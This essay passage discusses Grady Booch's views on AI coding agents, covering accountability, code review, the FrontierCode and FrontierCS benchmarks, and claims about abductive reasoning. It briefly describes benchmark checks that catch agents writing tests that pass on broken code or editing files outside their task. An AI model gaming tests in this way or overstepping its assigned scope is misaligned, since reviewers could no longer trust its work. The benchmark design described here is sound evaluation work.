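Even if agents become as good as people at weighing cost, law and risk, someone would still have to answer for the tax program. If it wrongly charges a million people, a court can order the tax authority to repay them, and the authority can dismiss the official who approved the program. Neither can hold an agent responsible in that way. On Booch's ethical question, an agent could likewise set out the arguments for and against tracking people all day, but whoever orders the system is responsible for that choice.

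The need for someone to answer for a program protects fewer jobs than it might seem to, because that person need not be an engineer and can approve the work of many agents. Producing more code does not help once checking is the bottleneck. Myers describes a "review economy", in which AI produces changes faster than people can check them. In one demonstration, an agent returned changes to 48 files a few minutes after Myers asked for them.

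Checking also takes skill. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger quotes an article by Shaw, Michael Hilton and George Fairbanks, who compare a programmer without design skills to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who could start a spell but did not know how to manage it. An official who approves a program she does not understand is responsible for it but does not really control it.

Organisations that are accountable for their software therefore have good reason to keep engineers who understand it. How many they need depends on how much each engineer can check, and agents can help with the checking too. A company that once had a hundred engineers might keep ten, and Booch could still be right about what those ten do.

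## Booch on AI coding tools and the quality of their code

Those ten engineers would spend much of their time deciding whether to trust code that agents wrote. Booch's views on how far to trust it come partly from using the tools. He told The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2026 that he had worked with Claude in JavaScript, Swift, Python and PHP, mainly to understand libraries whose documentation he found poor.

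### What he likes about the tools

Booch got his D3 diagram working without studying the library first. He recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's view that people only understand what they have worked out for themselves, but said he was curious about too many things to do that every time. This is a sensible choice for someone with decades of experience, who can read the code afterwards and see roughly what it does. A beginner who does the same gets a working diagram but learns much less.

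He is also enthusiastic about throwaway programs, which used to take longer to write than the time they saved. Suppose an office manager spends ten minutes a week renaming scanned invoices. If a programmer needs two days to automate the job, the program takes almost two years to save that much time. If an AI tool automates it in a quarter of an hour, the program takes two weeks. Booch says that anyone who plans to throw a program away can build it however they like.

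Booch compares the non-programmers who now make software to the hobbyists of the early personal computer. Artists took to machines such as the Amiga, and people who loved games found a new medium. Most of what they made didn't last, but some of the ideas did, and he expects the same now. The accountant whose scripts he celebrated knows what the totals should be, so she will probably notice if they are wrong, but she is less likely to notice an error that occurs only in leap years.

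### "Unreliable narrators"

In late 2024, in the interview that Coconote transcribes, Booch said LLMs were "unreliable narrators" because of how they are built, and added, "They do not reason. They do not understand." An LLM learns which text tends to follow which, so a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. Some of the resulting errors in code are easy to notice because the program stops, such as when the model calls a function that the library doesn't have. Others are harder to spot. If the code rounds the tax on each line of an invoice when the rules require rounding only the total, the program still runs, and the accounts can be a few pence out for months.

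Booch has since dropped part of this view. In February 2026 he told Oxide and Friends that LLMs can do induction and deduction, both kinds of reasoning. He has kept the rest. According to the notes for a later interview on Brapodd, he still calls the tools unreliable narrators, though fast and sometimes impressive.

Booch and Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of the AI companies, also argued in 2024 that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns. This was a poor guide to what coding tools would soon be able to do, though Booch could fairly answer that the tools improved only partly because of model size. Agents also run their code and read the error messages, which removes most of the errors that produce them. This helps much less with errors that produce no message, such as rounding mistakes.

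As a precaution, Booch treats an LLM as a very energetic intern who won't stop talking or go to sleep. For critical work, he keeps what he calls an "air gap" between the model and his production code, meaning he reads everything before it goes in. He accepts that other organisations face different risks and may choose differently.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Most older coding benchmarks only ran tests on a model's code, so they missed many faults that a careful reader would catch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR in which models that scored well on such benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, would have rejected. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change.

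Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and also wrote the marking scheme. A change that fails any of the criteria marked as blockers scores zero, and one that passes them all earns points for qualities such as readability. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem. Another checks for edits to files the agent had no reason to touch.

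In one task, the agent had to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Simplified, the maintainer wanted this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes your settings.\n"
              << "Make a copy first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something more like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This deletes your settings.\n";
std::cerr     << "Make a copy first.\n";
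```

Both versions print the same two lines, because `LOG_WARNING` currently sends its text to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. But if someone later changes it to send warnings to a file, the second version will put half of each warning in the file and leave the other half on the screen. No test of the current behaviour would catch this. It is a small example of what Booch means by architecture, where the problem appears only when someone makes a change. But a zero is a harsh score for something the maintainer could fix in a minute.

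In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has stricter marking and larger tasks, whose model solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Six models that scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, lost about a sixth of its score, while SWE-2 lost more than half. So models that look about equally good on small changes can differ widely on larger ones, which is a reason to distrust impressions formed from small jobs.

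Maintainers would probably reject less than 54.5% of the leader's changes, even though it scored only 45.5%. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of changes that pass must be at least as high as the score. For example, if passing changes earned 80% of their points on average, about 57% of all changes would have passed (0.455 / 0.80 = 0.57). Maintainers also reject many changes from people, so the score doesn't measure how far agents are behind human contributors.

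Even so, it supports Booch's view that somebody has to read the code. Cognition sells an agent, yet it says that models still have trouble working out what users want, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Booch gives a similar account of what engineers are needed for. It is unclear whether training will gradually remove these faults or whether they are built into the technology, though Booch thinks at least one of them is built in.

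### Abductive reasoning

On Oxide and Friends, Booch said that LLMs are "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", which he defined as producing theories from data. Philosophers often call it inference to the best explanation, and programmers do it whenever they look for the cause of a bug.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An engineer can deduce that if the program takes a payment for every order it receives, receiving the same order twice will produce two payments. She can infer by induction that the next double charge will come from a phone, because the last forty did. Neither inference explains why the shop receives the same order twice. She uses abduction when she guesses that a phone sometimes loses its signal after the payment has gone through but before the confirmation arrives, so the app treats the order as failed and sends it again. This would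 explain both the double charges and why they come from phones, and she can test it by cutting the connection at that moment.

Coding agents already seem to do this. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes its tasks as real, difficult issues from open-source projects, and fixing an issue often means finding its cause first. The best models scored more than 50%. Booch could reply that the lost confirmation is a well-known fault, so a model only has to remember it. But an experienced engineer would remember it too, and nobody would say she had failed to reason. His claim would then apply only to explanations nobody has thought of before.

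As an example, Booch says that an LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells or viruses, because they lay outside its training data. Cells are a bad example, since Robert Hooke described them in 1665 and biologists had proposed by 1839 that all plants and animals consist of them. Viruses are a better example, but the evidence for them came from experiments in the 1890s, when researchers found that sap from diseased tobacco plants stayed infectious after they had filtered out the bacteria. A human who only read books from before 1850 would not have discovered viruses either. The example shows that discovery needs new observations, which an agent can make if it can run a program, cut its connection and watch what happens.

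Booch's only other argument is that an LLM has no theory to build from, which is more or less what he is trying to prove. Models may turn out to be worse at abduction than at other kinds of reasoning, but he hasn't given good grounds for the much stronger claim that they are "architecturally incapable" of it.

### Familiar patterns and new problems

Booch also sees a limit on the kind of work the tools can do. In the February interview, he went further than his usual remark about familiar patterns and said that his way of working with Cursor "only works" for things people have done hundreds of times before.

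The hosts of Oxide and Friends gave him an awkward example that same week. A colleague had used Claude to write Lua programs for an obscure part of ZFS, a system for managing data on disks. The colleague didn't know the Lua language and had never heard of that part of ZFS. The hosts said nobody would have started the work without Claude. They also quoted the colleague's remark that the tools are "down for whatever", and one host added that a model never asks why anyone wants something or whether there is a better way. So Claude could cope with unfamiliar technology, but a person had to decide that the job was worth doing.

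Compilers are also very different from web applications. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments*, his running notes on software, that one group used LLMs to copy the behaviour of an existing COBOL compiler in a different language, producing 70,000 lines of code in three days. He treats it as another sign that LLMs are good at moving existing code to a new platform. The engineering is impressive, but it is not much of a test of invention because, as with the old tax program, the original supplies the right answer to every test.

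FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, is a better benchmark. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that its creators took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 28 times and GPT-6 Astra 22 times. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, but repeating what the researchers did would not have been enough to pass.

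These results count against the strict version of Booch's claim, because code that beats published research is not the kind people have written hundreds of times. The looser version, that the tools are best at familiar work, may still be true of large systems. Each FrontierCS 2 task gave the agent a clear gap to fill, and its work was compared with the researchers' own code, but a hospital that wants a new records system has no such code for comparison.

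Testing is a further difficulty with pacemakers and underground railways, both of which Booch has worked on. A pacemaker's program has to send each pulse at the right moment, on a small chip, in a body that the agent cannot observe. An agent can try out a web page a thousand times in an afternoon, but realistic trials of a pacemaker are slow and expensive, so agents will probably improve more slowly in such fields.

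Training on familiar work may also affect the designs that agents choose. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on which strategic tasks suit LLMs, attributes their strengths and weaknesses to their sensitivity to how often things appear in the training data. If a thousand projects store customer records one way and ten use a better way, a model will favour the more common way. Often that is fine, because the next engineer will recognise the design. It is a problem when the project is unusual and nobody notices. This tendency is probably weaker where developers can reward a model for measurable results, and strongest in design, where there is little to measure.

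One of the Oxide hosts also worried that a model that can handle more complexity than programmers can has less need for simple designs, which programmers look for partly because they can't hold complicated ones in their heads. Booch replied that no abstraction is perfect and that experienced engineers can sense when one is wrong, though this helps only if an experienced engineer is checking the work.

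### Checking the code and learning how to check it

Booch's air gap works for one person with a modest amount of code, but it would not have worked for the COBOL compiler. Checking the 70,000 lines produced in three days would take 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, at 400 lines an hour, which is brisk for careful reading. A team that produces code this fast has to rely on something other than reading every line.

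Tests are the obvious substitute, and Fowler stresses how valuable good ones are for this kind of copying. For new software, someone first has to write down what the program should do, and long specifications are also hard to review. Fowler passes on a suggestion to have an LLM interview a human expert to check whether the specification is right. The expert then answers specific questions instead of having to spot what is missing from a long document.

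Mathematical proof can go further than tests because it covers every possible input. Booch said in 2024 that he had seen it used on systems where people might die, but only for parts of them, because proofs deal with what a program does and not with space and time. His point about time is too sweeping, since engineers have methods for proving that a system meets its deadlines. But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. If the specification has the wrong rounding rule, a program that rounds incorrectly can still be proved to match it.

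So people still have to judge whether the code does what it should, and Booch thinks only experience teaches them how. Without it, he says, you can't tell when an LLM is making things up. Engineers use the term "code smells" for signs that something is wrong with a design, even if they can't yet say exactly what. People have mostly learned to notice these signs by writing, maintaining and fixing code, work that agents are taking over.

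*Build to Last* (2025), an essay based on an interview with the programmer Chris Lattner, reports that junior engineers describe "vibe-coding" their way through problems without understanding the solutions. This evidence is anecdotal, and older programmers have always complained about younger ones. Senior developers sounded more cheerful at a retreat on the future of software held by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Fowler wrote in February 2026 that they thought they had a bright future working on architecture, and that some who had barely programmed for ten years were doing it again with LLMs. He admits that one would expect a gathering of senior developers to think this. A few days later, he noted that one of the main themes in the retreat's summary was "Where does the rigor go?"

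Booch agreed with his Oxide hosts that universities should still teach the fundamentals, just as they still teach assembly language, which hardly any students will write at work. But most programmers could safely let their assembly skills fade because compilers are reliable. Agents are not yet that reliable, so programmers who use them need to keep the skills that agents replace.

Booch also advises reading code. The Brapodd notes list homework for listeners, which is to study the source code of a system quite unlike their own, such as the early drawing program MacPaint or the Linux kernel. Reading good code is useful preparation for reviewing an agent's code, but it doesn't show a beginner what it is like to be responsible for a bad decision two years later. Beginners need a job to learn that, and employers have a reason not to offer one. If a firm lets a junior engineer spend a week on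 something an agent could do in ten minutes, the firm pays for the training, and a competitor may later hire the trained engineer.
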